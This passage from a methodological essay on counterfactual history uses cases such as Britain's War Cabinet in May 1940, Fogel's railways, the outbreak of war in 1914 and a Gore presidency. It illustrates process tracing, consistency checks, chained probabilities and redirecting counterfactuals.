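| Neville Chamberlain, the previous prime minister | Supports trying Mussolini | Would go a little further, to keep the French in good temper | Against an approach now, but would consider decent terms |
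| Arthur Greenwood, Labour | Willing to try, but expects the talks to fail | Thinks going further would be heading for disaster | Calls resistance a gamble, but opposes capitulation |
| Clement Attlee, Labour leader | Says little, and seems to side with Churchill | Objects that Britain would end up asking for peace terms | Joins the general agreement with Chamberlain |
| Churchill | Opposes talks that would cost Britain power, but does not object to some approach | Will not ask for terms, but would consider an offer | Puts the odds against decent terms at a thousand to one |

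The approach easily passes the hoop test. The foreign secretary proposed it, and on 26 May he read his colleagues a draft he had discussed with Reynaud. A historian who relied on Churchill's war memoirs would have concluded that it failed, because Churchill wrote that the question of fighting on alone never reached the War Cabinet's agenda. McMenamin (2016) quotes the biographer Roy Jenkins, who called this a "breathtakingly bland piece of misinformation".

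The best candidate for a smoking gun is Chamberlain's own account. He wrote that Halifax thought Britain could approach Mussolini and still reject the terms if they were impossible, and added, "I supported this view." Chamberlain was not writing to persuade his colleagues, and he had no obvious reason to invent his support.

Churchill's failure to object on 26 May is weaker evidence. He had been prime minister for barely two weeks, and Chamberlain still led the Conservative Party. Churchill may have been avoiding a quarrel he was not yet sure of winning. Halifax came close to resigning the next day, and Churchill took him for a walk in the garden to calm him down.

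There is also good evidence on the other side. By the afternoon of 27 May, Attlee and Greenwood had spoken against the approach, as had Archibald Sinclair, the Liberal leader, who attended the meetings without being a full member of the War Cabinet. Halifax admitted that the issue was "probably academic", since Hitler was unlikely to offer anything Britain could accept. Owen suspects that even Chamberlain had come to see Halifax as defeatist by then. Hill finds more hesitation, at least about the longer term. On 28 May the ministers agreed with Chamberlain that Britain should be ready to consider decent terms if it ever received them.

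On this evidence, an immediate approach was a realistic option on 26 May, when two of the five ministers supported it, a third was willing to try it and the prime minister did not object. It was much less realistic a day later.

### When the option closed

Capoccia and Kelemen's work on critical junctures, the short periods when choices matter unusually much, helps date when an alternative was open. These periods are short relative to how long their effects last, so a juncture can take years if its consequences last for generations. A period can still count as a juncture if leaders seriously considered a change and then rejected it.

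May 1940 fits this description. In *Wendepunkte*, the German edition of his *Fateful Choices*, Kershaw (2010) lists Britain's decision to keep fighting as the first of ten decisions, taken within nineteen months, that largely determined the course of the war. Kershaw also notes that David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, saw himself as the next head of government if Britain could reach a settlement with Germany, and that some others did too. This straw-in-the-wind evidence suggests that people outside the Cabinet took a negotiated peace seriously, but not that the Cabinet would have sought one.

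A researcher dates the start of a juncture to when a constraint on the actors' choices gave way. In this case the constraint was the belief that France would hold. In mid-May, Churchill had asked a committee under Chamberlain to study the consequences of a French defeat, but on the assumption that Britain would carry on. Chamberlain was already writing in his diary that Britain would be "fighting only for better terms, not for victory". According to Hill, however, the Cabinet did not accept that France was beyond saving until 26 May. For the Cabinet's choice, 25 or 26 May is therefore a reasonable start date, even though the military collapse had begun well before.

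The end is harder to date because the two options closed at different times. The War Cabinet met at 4 p.m. on 28 May to discuss a new French request for a joint approach to Italy. It broke off so that Churchill could speak to about 25 ministers from outside the War Cabinet, who backed him. When it met again at 7 p.m., he reported their support, and the War Cabinet settled the wording of a refusal. The telegram to Reynaud went out at 11.40 that night.

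Even this telegram left open "the possibility of an approach to Signor Mussolini at some time". An agenda in The National Archives for a later meeting, during the Dunkirk evacuation, also includes a suggested direct approach to Mussolini. But such an agenda item is weak evidence that the option was still open, since ministers may only have been discussing what to tell the French. Italy's declaration of war on 10 June ended any prospect of neutral Italian mediation.

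The option of considering terms later faded more slowly. By 4 June, ships had brought 338,226 Allied soldiers back from Dunkirk, which made survival look more likely. On 6 June Churchill told his colleagues that the government would not join peace negotiations in any circumstances, although the Cabinet had never formally decided this. Suggestions from the Vatican at the end of June did not reach the War Cabinet. On 10 July ministers discussed a German peace feeler and agreed not to reply. Hitler made a public offer on 19 July, and Halifax rejected it on the radio three days later.

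Halifax's change of mind shows that leaders can abandon an option even when nothing new prevents them from taking it. Hill sees nothing in the events of those weeks that undermined Halifax's earlier case for exploring peace terms, and credits Churchill's leadership with persuading him. The Cabinet could still have asked for terms in July, but its members no longer wanted to. To judge whether an outcome was still avoidable, a historian therefore has to date the loss of willingness to act separately from the loss of ability.

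Other actors may have their own decision points. Hitler made no serious peace offer in late May, when the Cabinet was least sure of itself. Hill thinks even a generous offer around 27 May would probably have strengthened Halifax's position without changing British policy.

### Where the record stops

Analysts can use process tracing to follow the ministers' decisions up to the refusal of 28 May. Levy points out that an antecedent that never happened left no observations, so nobody can reconstruct its consequences from documents. Analysts have to reason from theory about what would have happened after the point of divergence.

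An approach to Mussolini would have led to peace only if he had agreed to mediate, Hitler had offered terms that left Britain independent, and the Cabinet had accepted them. Halifax thought Hitler's awareness of Germany's internal weaknesses might make him moderate. Churchill thought any terms would stop Britain rearming. He also argued that by the time Britain walked out of talks, its will to fight would be gone. These were theories about how dictators bargain and how morale works, and the War Cabinet's minutes cannot show whether they were correct.

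The record contains some evidence about the first steps of the other path. Levy notes that leaders sometimes leave traces of what they intended to do in various circumstances. On 27 May, for example, the War Cabinet considered what would happen if Hitler offered France terms and invited a British delegate to Paris, and thought the answer could only be "No". Yet at the same meeting, Churchill said he would consider an offer if told what it was. Such statements are useful, but people often act differently when an imagined situation becomes real.

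A similar action that somebody took may be better evidence. President Franklin Roosevelt had already approached Mussolini at the request of Britain and France, and by 28 May Italy had sent a hostile reply. The Italian ambassador had also not responded to Halifax's overture. A direct approach would have included more precise concessions, but these rebuffs make it unlikely that Mussolini would have helped. The approach was therefore probably still possible on 26 May, but it probably would not have brought peace.

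Scholars disagree about how far counterfactuals should rely on theory. In Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, Niall Ferguson rejects Levy's rule that counterfactuals should agree with well-established generalisations, because he thinks history has none. Elman replies that Levy also thinks they are scarce. Levy proposes using narrower generalisations that hold under particular conditions, and drawing on different theories for different steps. He also quotes Kershaw's more cautious advice to keep to "short-range counterfactuals". A historian who follows that advice might ask whether the Cabinet would have sent the approach and how Mussolini would have answered, but not what Europe would have looked like in 1950.

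### Criticisms of process tracing

One objection is that passing a few tests falls well short of explaining an outcome. David Waldner, who contributed to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing*, argues for a standard of completeness. It requires researchers to draw a causal graph whose steps are together sufficient for the outcome, match every step to events in the case, identify the mechanism linking each step to the next, and rule out rival explanations.

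Few historical studies could meet this standard. It also leads to infinite regress, a problem Bennett (2015) discusses, because a researcher can always look for another step between any two. And it is stricter than a study of avoidability needs. To show that an approach to Mussolini was still an open option on 26 May, a historian does not have to explain everything that led to its rejection.

Waldner's objection does have force against claims about why the option closed. Hill argues that Churchill's leadership was decisive, and he has plenty of evidence that Churchill dominated the discussion and that his colleagues came to agree with him, but it is much harder to show that they agreed because he dominated. For instance, Churchill asked the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether Britain could fight on alone, wording the question to invite a yes, and they answered that it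 could. Hill concedes that nobody can show whether the wording influenced them.

Another objection is that researchers choose and interpret evidence to suit themselves. The Chiefs of Staff wrote that Germany had "most of the cards" but that they believed British morale would make up for this. Owen finds the report convincing and reads it as support for fighting on. Hill counts five pessimistic, two optimistic and three neutral paragraphs before the conclusion, and thinks the chiefs were trying not to predict success. Under each hypothesis, a historian who agreed with Owen would assign the report a different probability than one who agreed with Hill. Bayes' rule can't settle that disagreement, but using it requires both historians to state their probabilities, so others can see where they differ.

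Witnesses are also selective, and accounts of Churchill's meeting with the other ministers on 28 May differ in tone. Churchill told the War Cabinet that he could not remember senior politicians ever expressing themselves so emphatically, but the War Cabinet was divided and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. In his memoirs, ministers jump up, run to his chair and pat him on the back. Hugh Dalton, also present, recorded in his private account a murmur of approval, little further discussion and a question about evacuating the government. None of the three accounts includes any dissent, which is the safest thing to take from them.

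Records can also be missing. Nobody took minutes for part of one meeting on 26 May or for the conversation in the garden. Ferguson would admit only alternatives that contemporaries recorded. He accepts that this rule excludes some alternatives, but asks whether his critics would rather "hold a séance". Elman thinks Ferguson and Levy are closer than they realise. Ferguson allows forms of record other than paper, and Levy wants to include interviews with people who were present.

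The probabilities can take missing records into account. In the earlier hoop test, failing to find a proposal lowered the probability that the approach was live from 0.30 to 0.04. Suppose that half of all such records have disappeared, whichever hypothesis is true. The chance of finding a proposal is then 0.475 if the approach was live and 0.25 if it was not, and an empty search lowers the probability only to 0.23. This illustrates Mahoney's point that a hoop test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test when the archive is poor. An empty search is even weaker evidence if governments destroy embarrassing records on purpose.

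### Several causes at once

The updating formula requires hypotheses that cannot both be true. "The option was open" and "the option was not open" qualify, but explanations of why an option closed often do not. The *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article credits Zaks with showing that rival explanations can be compatible, or that one can include another. In May 1940, Churchill's arguments, the Chiefs of Staff report and Italy's hostility could all have helped end the approach, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the others.

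Jeong (2025), in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, recommends that historians spell out a counterfactual in two situations where intuition tends to go wrong, but does not think they need to do so every time they name a cause.

A supposed cause may have pre-empted another that would have had the same effect. If Churchill had kept quiet on 27 May, for example, Attlee and Greenwood might have led the resistance to Halifax. Comparing his resistance with theirs would show no difference in the result, and a historian might wrongly conclude that his had no effect. Comparing it with no resistance from anyone would show what it did. To judge whether the outcome was avoidable, though, the historian also needs to know whether Attlee and Greenwood really would have stepped in, because Churchill's silence could not have changed the outcome if they would have made up for it.

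Jeong proposes a sequence of counterfactual tests for the other situation, in which two or more antecedents seem to have played a similar role. For the War Cabinet, a historian could first suppose that Churchill had supported the approach, then that Italy had answered Roosevelt warmly, and then both. If the approach would have failed after either change alone but not after both, Churchill could not have saved it by himself.

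## Checking that the altered history is consistent and its steps probable

Documents can show that an alternative was open, but historians have to infer the rest of the altered history. Their reasoning may go wrong because its assumptions contradict one another, or because it takes so many steps that the result is improbable even though each step looks reasonable.

An analyst who changes one event has to decide what else would change with it. If Al Gore had won the US presidential election of 2000, the country would also have had different senior advisers and a different relationship between president and Congress. A historian who wants to know whether Gore would have invaded Iraq in 2003 has to make assumptions about these differences. Such assumptions are called connecting principles, and they must be consistent, a requirement known by the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "cotenability".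 Levy asks analysts to check them against the antecedent (here, Gore's victory), against how it came about, and against one another.

### America without railways

The best-known dispute about cotenability concerns the economist Robert Fogel, who asked in the 1960s how the American economy would have developed without railways. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) points out that calling railways crucial to American growth implies that the economy had no good alternative. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, Fogel measured how good the alternatives were by simulating the canals that Americans would have built and comparing the price of transport in that world with the real price.

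In 1890, 76% of farmland was within 40 miles of a waterway, counting disused canals, according to figures from Fogel that appear in National Review. Nearly all the remaining farmland was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. Fogel thought railways had no real advantage even there, because without them engineers would probably have developed the combustion engine much sooner, and cars and lorries could have replaced horse-drawn wagons. He concluded that railways had contributed much less to growth than historians supposed.

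The philosopher Jon Elster objected that it is inconsistent to suppose that Americans had car engines but no railways, because the technology behind the car would also have allowed them to build railways. A historian who supposes this has to explain why nobody put an engine on rails.

Levy mentions a possible reply, that laws, financial regulations or political pressure might have blocked railways but not the alternatives. This would remove the contradiction, but the historian would then have to imagine governments that opposed railways for decades and left lorries alone, and that policy might have affected growth in other ways. Whatever led governments to block railways might also have led them to block lorries. If canal owners had been powerful enough to ban railways, for instance, they would have had the same reason to ban lorries.

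Elster's objection affects only part of Fogel's estimate. Americans already knew how to dig canals, so Fogel could compare canal and railway prices without contradicting himself. The objection applies to the early lorries, which matter mainly for the farmland in the four states. A critic can often isolate a faulty assumption in this way and keep whatever doesn't depend on it. *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), a reply to Elster, finds little disagreement in principle between him and economic historians about how to use counterfactuals.

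Consistency alone does not make an estimate correct. Two economists at the Minneapolis Fed later re-examined Fogel's work and found that the railways' contribution may have been much greater than he concluded.

The dispute also points to a general difficulty, which is that a theory of invention good enough to predict what would have replaced the railways might well predict that someone would have invented railways. A weaker theory allows for a history without railways but gives less guidance about what would have happened instead.

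### Evidence for each step

A consistent story can still be false, so every step also needs evidence. Under the projectability rule, some of that evidence has to come from other real cases. If a historian argues that Gore would have resisted pressure for war because cautious leaders usually do, the historian can check whether other cautious leaders resisted similar pressure. Without such checks, a historian could invent a new theory for every case.

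Well-tested generalisations are scarce in world politics, so Levy lets analysts use different theories for different steps. The theories must still be reasonably consistent. If leaders calculate calmly in the second step but panic in the fourth, the analyst has to explain what changed.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes set a much stricter standard. He held that a counterfactual inference is justified only if it belongs to a "system of statistical contingency" for which there is reasonable evidence. In practice, this means knowing how often the consequent follows in conditions like those of the altered history. Levy gives American football as an example. Analysts have enough data to estimate a team's probability of winning from any point in a game, and therefore how much a dropped pass lowered it, but no comparable data exist for decisions to invade Iraq.

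Levy thinks Dawes's standard goes too far. He agrees that statistics are often the most compelling evidence, but he accepts other kinds when statistics are unavailable. He praises Frank Harvey's *Explaining the Iraq War*, which draws on Gore's beliefs and personality, his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of US intelligence and Gore's likely dealings with Saddam Hussein. Harvey concludes that Gore, as president, would probably have gone to war as well. Much of this evidence describes people and institutions as they were when the two histories diverged, so it applies to the altered history as much as to the real one.

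Under Dawes's standard, hardly anyone could say whether a particular war was avoidable. Levy's standard, however, sets no clear minimum, so two historians who read all of Harvey's evidence could put the chance of war under Gore at 40% and 80% respectively. As a compromise, an analyst could use Levy's standard but record which steps rest on measured frequencies, and give a range for those that rest on judgement.

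### Staying close to the change

Under the proximity rule, analysts should have less confidence in a consequent the further it is from the antecedent, in time and in number of steps. At every extra step, other events can intervene, including events that restore the original outcome.

Fearon argues for the rule using cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that switch on and off in a fixed way that depends on their neighbours. Even very simple automata can behave regularly over short periods and irregularly over long ones.

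A long row of cells gives a small example of how this can happen. Each cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Two runs start from the same row, except that one cell is changed in the second. After one step, the runs differ in two cells, one on each side of the changed cell. After two steps, they still differ in two cells, which are now further apart. At the third step there are four differences, although an observer might have expected the pair to keep moving outwards. Over the next five steps, the number of differences is 2, 4, 4, 8 and 2.

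Anyone who knows the rule that a deterministic process follows can calculate every step. Historians don't know the rules of history, if it has any, and can rely only on regularities observed over short periods. Fearon would therefore assess a counterfactual only where the causal mechanisms are well understood and the counterfactual covers too little time and space for several mechanisms to interact chaotically.

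Robert Richards, the critic of Peter Bowler's history without Darwin, goes further and argues, in a passage quoted by Zhao, that removing a significant cause "must have unpredictable ramifying consequences". Yet he also claims that another naturalist would probably have taken Darwin's place. That is a fairly short-range prediction about the altered history, so he seems to trust some counterfactuals.

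The rule has exceptions. Levy notes that some trends, such as the value of the stock market, are easier to predict over the long term than the short term. A historian may be sure that a besieged town with no food would eventually have surrendered, without knowing in which week. Long-range predictions are more believable when they concern a broad result that many sequences of events would produce.

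### Multiplying the steps

The probability that a whole chain of steps happens is the product of each step's probability given the antecedent and all the earlier steps. A chain can therefore be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and ten steps at 0.9 each give about 0.35.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
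|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Small errors in the probability of each step compound over a long chain. Few historians could say whether a step in an imagined history has a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, but the probability of ten such steps all happening is 0.11 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

Describing the same events in more detail should not change their joint probability. Two steps at 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.81, so the chain of ten steps at 0.9 could be almost the same story as the chain of five at 0.8, told in more detail. An analyst who splits one step into two has to give each part a higher probability than the original step had, or the added detail alone will make the counterfactual look less probable.

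Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one path, but several paths may lead to the same consequent. Suppose the five-step path has a probability of 0.33, and that when it fails, other paths produce the consequent half the time. The consequent then has a probability of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.66. A consequent is therefore at least as likely as any single path to it, and may be much more likely.

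In May 1940, for example, the British War Cabinet had to choose whether to approach Mussolini about peace. Peace by this route required Mussolini to mediate, Hitler to offer acceptable terms and the Cabinet to agree. With invented probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7 for these steps, the route has a probability of about 0.04. If it failed, there might still have been a 5% chance of peace by another route, such as a direct German offer, making the total chance of peace after an approach about 9%. To judge whether the approach could have ended the war, a historian would have to compare that 9% with the chance of peace without an approach.

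Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to argue that history is contingent, then describe what would have followed as if it were almost certain. If a chance event could have changed what happened in 1914, others could also have changed the imagined history that followed.

### Whether the data reach far enough

Researchers who use statistics face a similar problem. With data on presidential approval and inflation in the United States, a researcher can estimate how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model will also give an estimate for a rise of 200 points, although the data contain nothing like it. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, use this example to ask at what point between the two the estimates stop being reliable. The usual margins of error don't show this, because calculating them requires assuming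 that the model is correct.

King and Zeng prove that models can disagree more as a counterfactual moves away from the data. Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the predictions of two models for a counterfactual x. Suppose the models agree at the centre of the data, and their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂. If x lies at a distance d from that centre, then

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × d.

For example, if the two models' steepest slopes are 2 and 3, their predictions can differ by up to 5 at a distance of 1, and by up to 50 at a distance of 10. The formula sets only an upper limit, so the models may still agree far from the data. But if they disagree there, we can't tell from the data which one to believe.

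King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, propose a practical test of whether the counterfactual lies inside the convex hull of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two, each case is like a nail in a board, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the nails. This extends to any number of variables. The researcher interpolates between real cases if the counterfactual is inside the hull and extrapolates beyond them if it is outside.

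A counterfactual can fail even if each of its features is common. If all the rich countries in a dataset are democracies and all the poor ones are autocracies, a rich autocracy lies outside the hull. This is roughly why an autocratic Canada in 1996 fails the test in King and Zeng's data. An autocratic Poland in 1990 passes because some real autocracies resembled Poland in the other measured respects.

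King and Zeng also applied the test to Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's study of 124 civil wars. That study looked at large United Nations operations that combined peacekeeping with civilian work, such as overseeing elections. It found that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher with such an operation than without one. That increase would raise a 50% chance of success to 96%.

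To test this result, King and Zeng imagined removing the UN operation from the seven wars that had one and adding one to all the others. None of these altered wars lay inside the hull. They made one small change to the statistical model, allowing the effect of an operation to depend on how long the war had lasted. The two models gave almost identical predictions for all but six of the real wars, but very different ones for the altered wars. In the original model, an operation multiplies the odds of success by 23 however long the war was. In the new one, the multiplier is about 1.3 for a very short war and rises with the war's length.

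A counterfactual that fails the test may still be true, and King and Zeng take no position on whether UN operations work. But failure means that the answer may depend more on the choice of model than on the evidence. To solve this, the researcher needs more data, better theory or a question closer to the known cases, not more models of the same data. A historian who tried to settle the dispute about Rwanda with statistics on other UN missions could easily run into the same problem.

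The test can be too strict when there are few cases and many variables. To pass, a war without a UN operation would have to resemble a blend of the seven wars that had one, on all ten of the other variables at once, and hardly any war could. The disagreement between the two models is therefore better evidence of a problem than the failed test, because it shows that a reasonable change in assumptions changes the answer.

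The test can also be too lenient, because the hull may contain large regions with no cases. King and Zeng therefore also measure how much of the data lies near each counterfactual. On average, only 1.3% of the cases lay near each altered war.

### Signs that a counterfactual has failed

A counterfactual has failed this stage if any of these is true:

- An assumption behind a later step would also have prevented the antecedent.
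- The analyst removes a contradiction by adding a new law, motive or event, then ignores its other effects.
- A step depends on a generalisation that nobody has checked against any other case.
- The steps are only probable, but the analyst treats the final result as nearly certain.
- The analyst predicts a specific result many steps away without estimating the probability of the whole chain.
- Two reasonable theories or models fit the known cases equally well but disagree about the altered one, and the analyst reports only one of them.

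## Asking whether the same outcome would have come by another route

An altered history can be consistent and probable and still lead to the same outcome as the real one. Suppose a bodyguard stops an assassin whose attack would have started a war. If the two countries remain on the brink, another incident may start the war a year later, and the bodyguard will only have postponed it. Analysts therefore have to look for redirecting counterfactuals, which are later events, like that second incident, that would bring history back to the same outcome. Their findings often determine whether the outcome counts as avoidable, because removing one trigger matters little if another would have had the same effect.

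### Standing conditions and sparks

Levy describes the idea as a "powder keg" model. Standing conditions, such as hostile alliances, and a spark, such as an assassination, are each necessary for the outcome and together sufficient for it. Removing one particular spark leaves the conditions in place, so an analyst has to ask whether another spark would have come along.

In February 1965, Vietcong guerrillas attacked the barracks of American military advisers at Pleiku in South Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, urged him to respond with sustained bombing of North Vietnam. People often argue that the attack was an important cause of American escalation, but Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." He could count on the Vietcong to attack again. Levy adds that the United States could also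 have provoked an attack and blamed its enemy.

Better guards at Pleiku would therefore probably only have delayed the bombing. Escalation may still have been avoidable, however, because Johnson could have chosen not to use the attack as a pretext.

An example in Goertz and Levy helps show which condition to remove. A smoker lights a cigarette in a house with a gas leak, and the house explodes. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, a careless worker lights a cigarette and causes another explosion. Both explosions needed gas and a flame, but people blame the first on the leak and the second on the cigarette, because they blame whichever condition was rare. The rare condition is also the one to remove to prevent an explosion. In the house, somebody has to fix the leak, because a smoker who loses one match will soon light another. On the rig, the manager has to ban smoking, because the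 gas will keep coming back.

How much an actor gains by removing one spark depends on how many more would have followed. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a government averts a crisis that would certainly have caused a war, but the standing conditions persist. Each later crisis has a 0.1 chance of causing war, and n of them occur before the conditions end. The probability of war is then

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ.

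Averting the first crisis lowers the probability of war from 1 to about 0.65 if ten more crises follow, and to about 0.27 if three follow. If crises come twice a year, the two cases differ only in whether the dangerous conditions last another five years or another eighteen months.

| Chance that each crisis causes war | 1 more crisis | 3 more | 5 more | 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
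| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The formula assumes that the crises are equally dangerous and do not affect one another, but real crises often affect later ones. After Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908 and Russia had to accept it, Russian leaders resolved not to back down again. If the chance of war rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 over three crises, the total chance is 0.50, compared with 0.27 if it stays at 0.1. If governments learn from each crisis and the chance halves each time, starting from 0.1, the total is only 0.17.

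### Delay and prevention

Whether an action prevented an outcome or only delayed it depends partly on the period the analyst specifies for the outcome. An action could easily have prevented a general European war from beginning in 1914 without preventing one from beginning by 1925.

Delaying a war can prevent it if the dangerous conditions would have ended by a fixed date. Suppose those conditions will last five more years, with a 0.2 chance of war in each year. Without a truce, the total probability of war is 0.67. A one-year truce leaves four dangerous years and lowers the probability to 0.59, while a four-year truce leaves one and lowers it to 0.20. But if the five dangerous years start only when the truce expires, the probability is still 0.67 however long the truce lasts.

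Delay can also count as avoidance if the later outcome would have been much less harmful. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, Lebow suggests that Germany might soon have had to adopt a defensive war plan. It would then have had no reason to invade Belgium, and he thinks Britain would have stayed neutral, so a war that began in 1918 might have been smaller. But a later war might also have been worse. In one alternative future Lebow sketches, Europe avoids the First World War, but a continent dominated by Germany later confronts Britain and the United States, and both sides have nuclear weapons.

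The date matters just as much when an analyst imagines a lasting change. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that if the Spanish Armada had put an army ashore in 1588, Spain would almost certainly have conquered England. They also think the English would soon have thrown off Spanish rule, because Philip II's less capable successor would have struggled to hold such an overextended empire. On their account, England could easily have lost its independence in 1588 but would probably have regained it a few decades later. Lebow warns that even a brief occupation might have had lasting effects elsewhere in Europe, so a history can return to its original course in one respect and not in others.

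### Lebow's case that war in 1914 was contingent

The British historian F. H. Hinsley applied the streetcar argument to the First World War. If the Sarajevo crisis had not caused a great war, he wrote, "some other crisis would have precipitated a great war at no distant date". Lebow disagrees, arguing in his chapter for Goertz and Levy that suitable pretexts can be rare, and that the conditions for war might have faded before another appeared.

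Lebow thinks the assassination of Franz Ferdinand had six effects, all of them probably necessary for the decisions that led to war:

- It was a challenge that Austrian leaders believed they had to answer forcefully.
- It shocked the Austrian and German emperors and made them more willing to act.
- It removed the main advocate of peace in Vienna, who was Franz Ferdinand himself.
- It may have changed the mind of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, who had previously refused to risk war.
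- It helped Bethmann-Hollweg win the support of the German socialists, without which he would not have gone to war.
- It let the German leaders move towards war in small steps while convincing themselves that others were responsible.

Not every crisis would have had these effects. Lebow cites the historian Samuel Williamson, who suggests that Vienna would have responded differently if the assassin had killed Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Potiorek favoured war, and the archduke would have been alive to argue against it.

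A list of six requirements can make a suitable spark look rarer than it was, because the requirements are not independent. If they were, and each had a chance of one half, only one crisis in 64 would meet them all. But any spectacular attack on the dynasty would have angered both emperors, challenged Austria-Hungary and won sympathy among German workers. The archduke's absence from the debate is the effect that another crisis would have been least likely to reproduce.

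Lebow also argues that the danger would soon have passed. He traces the war to three largely independent developments: Germany's fear of fighting France and Russia at once, the threats to Austria-Hungary from the Balkans, and the Russian government's fear of another humiliation. These coincided for about two years. Germany's war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise. By 1916 or 1917, new Russian railways and weapons would have made this impossible. Lebow expects the German generals would then have had to plan for defence, which would have given them much less reason to strike first.

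Levy finds this picture of 1917 plausible but thinks it undermines Lebow's conclusion, because German leaders could also foresee that situation and would have been strongly motivated to prevent it. As Russia grew stronger, they would have had more reason to fight while they could still win. Levy therefore expects that Germany would have found or created another pretext for war before 1917. Delay can help those who want peace if the opportunity for war will close by a known date, but knowing that date also gives those prepared to fight a reason to act before it.

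Levy's argument is stronger than Hinsley's because it does not rely on chance. His chapter for Goertz and Levy lists earlier crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13, or about one every two years. At that rate, one or two more would have occurred by 1917. Two crises would have produced an even chance of general war if each had about a 0.29 chance of causing one, but none of the four earlier crises had done so. Crises may have been becoming more frequent, however, since Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia three times between December 1912 and October 1913. If six more had occurred by 1917, a chance of 0.11 each would have been enough.

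The best evidence against Levy is that Germany's political leaders refused repeated requests for war before 1914 from Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff. Lebow argues that the kaiser and the chancellor could not bear to take responsibility for starting a great war, and that the July crisis spared them from admitting that they were doing so. If he is right, they would have found it hard to manufacture a pretext. But Germany felt less threatened when they refused Moltke, so their restraint is only moderate evidence of what they would have done in 1916.

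Levy himself names another obstacle to the same war coming later. He holds that Germany supported Austria-Hungary in 1914 only because it assumed Britain would stay neutral, at least at first. German leaders would probably have had to make that mistake again for the later war to happen. Levy says he would begin comparing the two counterfactuals by asking whether the other factors behind Germany's decision would have persisted or recurred over the next two or three years.

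### Schroeder's case that it was unavoidable

Paul Schroeder can accept almost everything Lebow says about Sarajevo. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, he grants that chance may have played a large part in the events leading to the crisis. He reverses the test by asking what would have kept the peace, in 1914 and for a significant period afterwards, and finds that it would have taken too many difficult changes.

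Historians who consider the First World War avoidable usually assume that Germany and Austria-Hungary had safer ways to protect themselves. Schroeder objects that nobody has tested this assumption as carefully as the rest of the story. The Balkan Wars of 1912–13 had left Austria-Hungary without a reliable partner in the Balkans, and it could not afford to keep up in the arms race. Germany expected Russia's military expansion to leave its own army badly outnumbered by 1917. Schroeder argues that the two empires' diplomatic initiatives, both conciliatory and threatening, had regularly failed since 1890. He compares the great powers to passengers in a car on a mountain road who fight over the steering wheel and care more about controlling the car than about arriving safely.

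Lebow assumes that without a suitable crisis, peace would have continued until something ended it, while Schroeder assumes it would have failed once governments stopped working to maintain it. The Balkan Wars provide evidence for both views. The great powers stayed out of the fighting, which shows that they could still contain a crisis. But the settlement left Austria-Hungary weaker and more isolated, and so less willing to accept another like it.

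Lebow and Schroeder also disagree about whether the assassination was independent of the conditions that made war likely. Lebow stresses how easily the archduke could have survived, but Goertz and Levy read Schroeder as implying that the way the great powers conducted foreign policy was bound to produce events of this kind. Serbia's humiliation in 1909 had encouraged secret societies that worked against Austrian rule in Bosnia, and a Serbian officer involved in many of their conspiracies helped to arm the archduke's killers. More attacks were therefore likely, but an attack on a governor or a policeman might not have had the same effect in Vienna and Berlin.

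The political scientist William Thompson also emphasises standing conditions, but he is more cautious than Hinsley. He attributes the war to a combination of several rivalries between states, a shifting balance of power and a division into two blocs. Without Sarajevo, he writes, something else "might have (not would have)" led to the same outcome. He says he cannot tell from one case whether such triggers are rare or interchangeable. To find out, researchers would need to compare many tense periods and see how often incidents in them led to war.

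Specifying the period in which the outcome could occur resolves part of the dispute. A general war in the summer of 1914 was very probably avoidable. A leader of the Bosnian parliament had urged Potiorek to cancel the archduke's visit, so somebody had proposed an effective action to a person who could take it. It is much less clear whether cancelling the visit would have prevented a general war in the following ten years. Lebow's evidence is strongest for the shorter period and Schroeder's for the longer one.

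### Gore and the Iraq War

Changing a few disputed ballots in Florida would have given Al Gore victory in 2000. Few large political changes would have required altering so little history. Harvey concludes that Gore probably would still have invaded Iraq, though many people believe he would not have. Levy reports that this conclusion also leads Harvey to question how much George W. Bush mattered.

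Some of the factors Harvey examines, such as the president's beliefs and advisers, would have changed with the president. Others, such as public opinion and the constraints imposed by government organisations, would have stayed much the same. His conclusion holds only if the lasting pressures pushed towards war and Gore and his team would not have resisted them. Levy points out that scholars had long debated how far Bush's beliefs explained the war, but few had thought to study Gore's. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether Bush's beliefs had made a difference.

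Levy calls Harvey's book widely praised but contested. He notes that the conventional view of Gore rests on the same mix of evidence as Harvey's, including studies of leaders' beliefs. Neither side can prove its case just by finding gaps in the other's, because both have to predict what Gore would have done as president.

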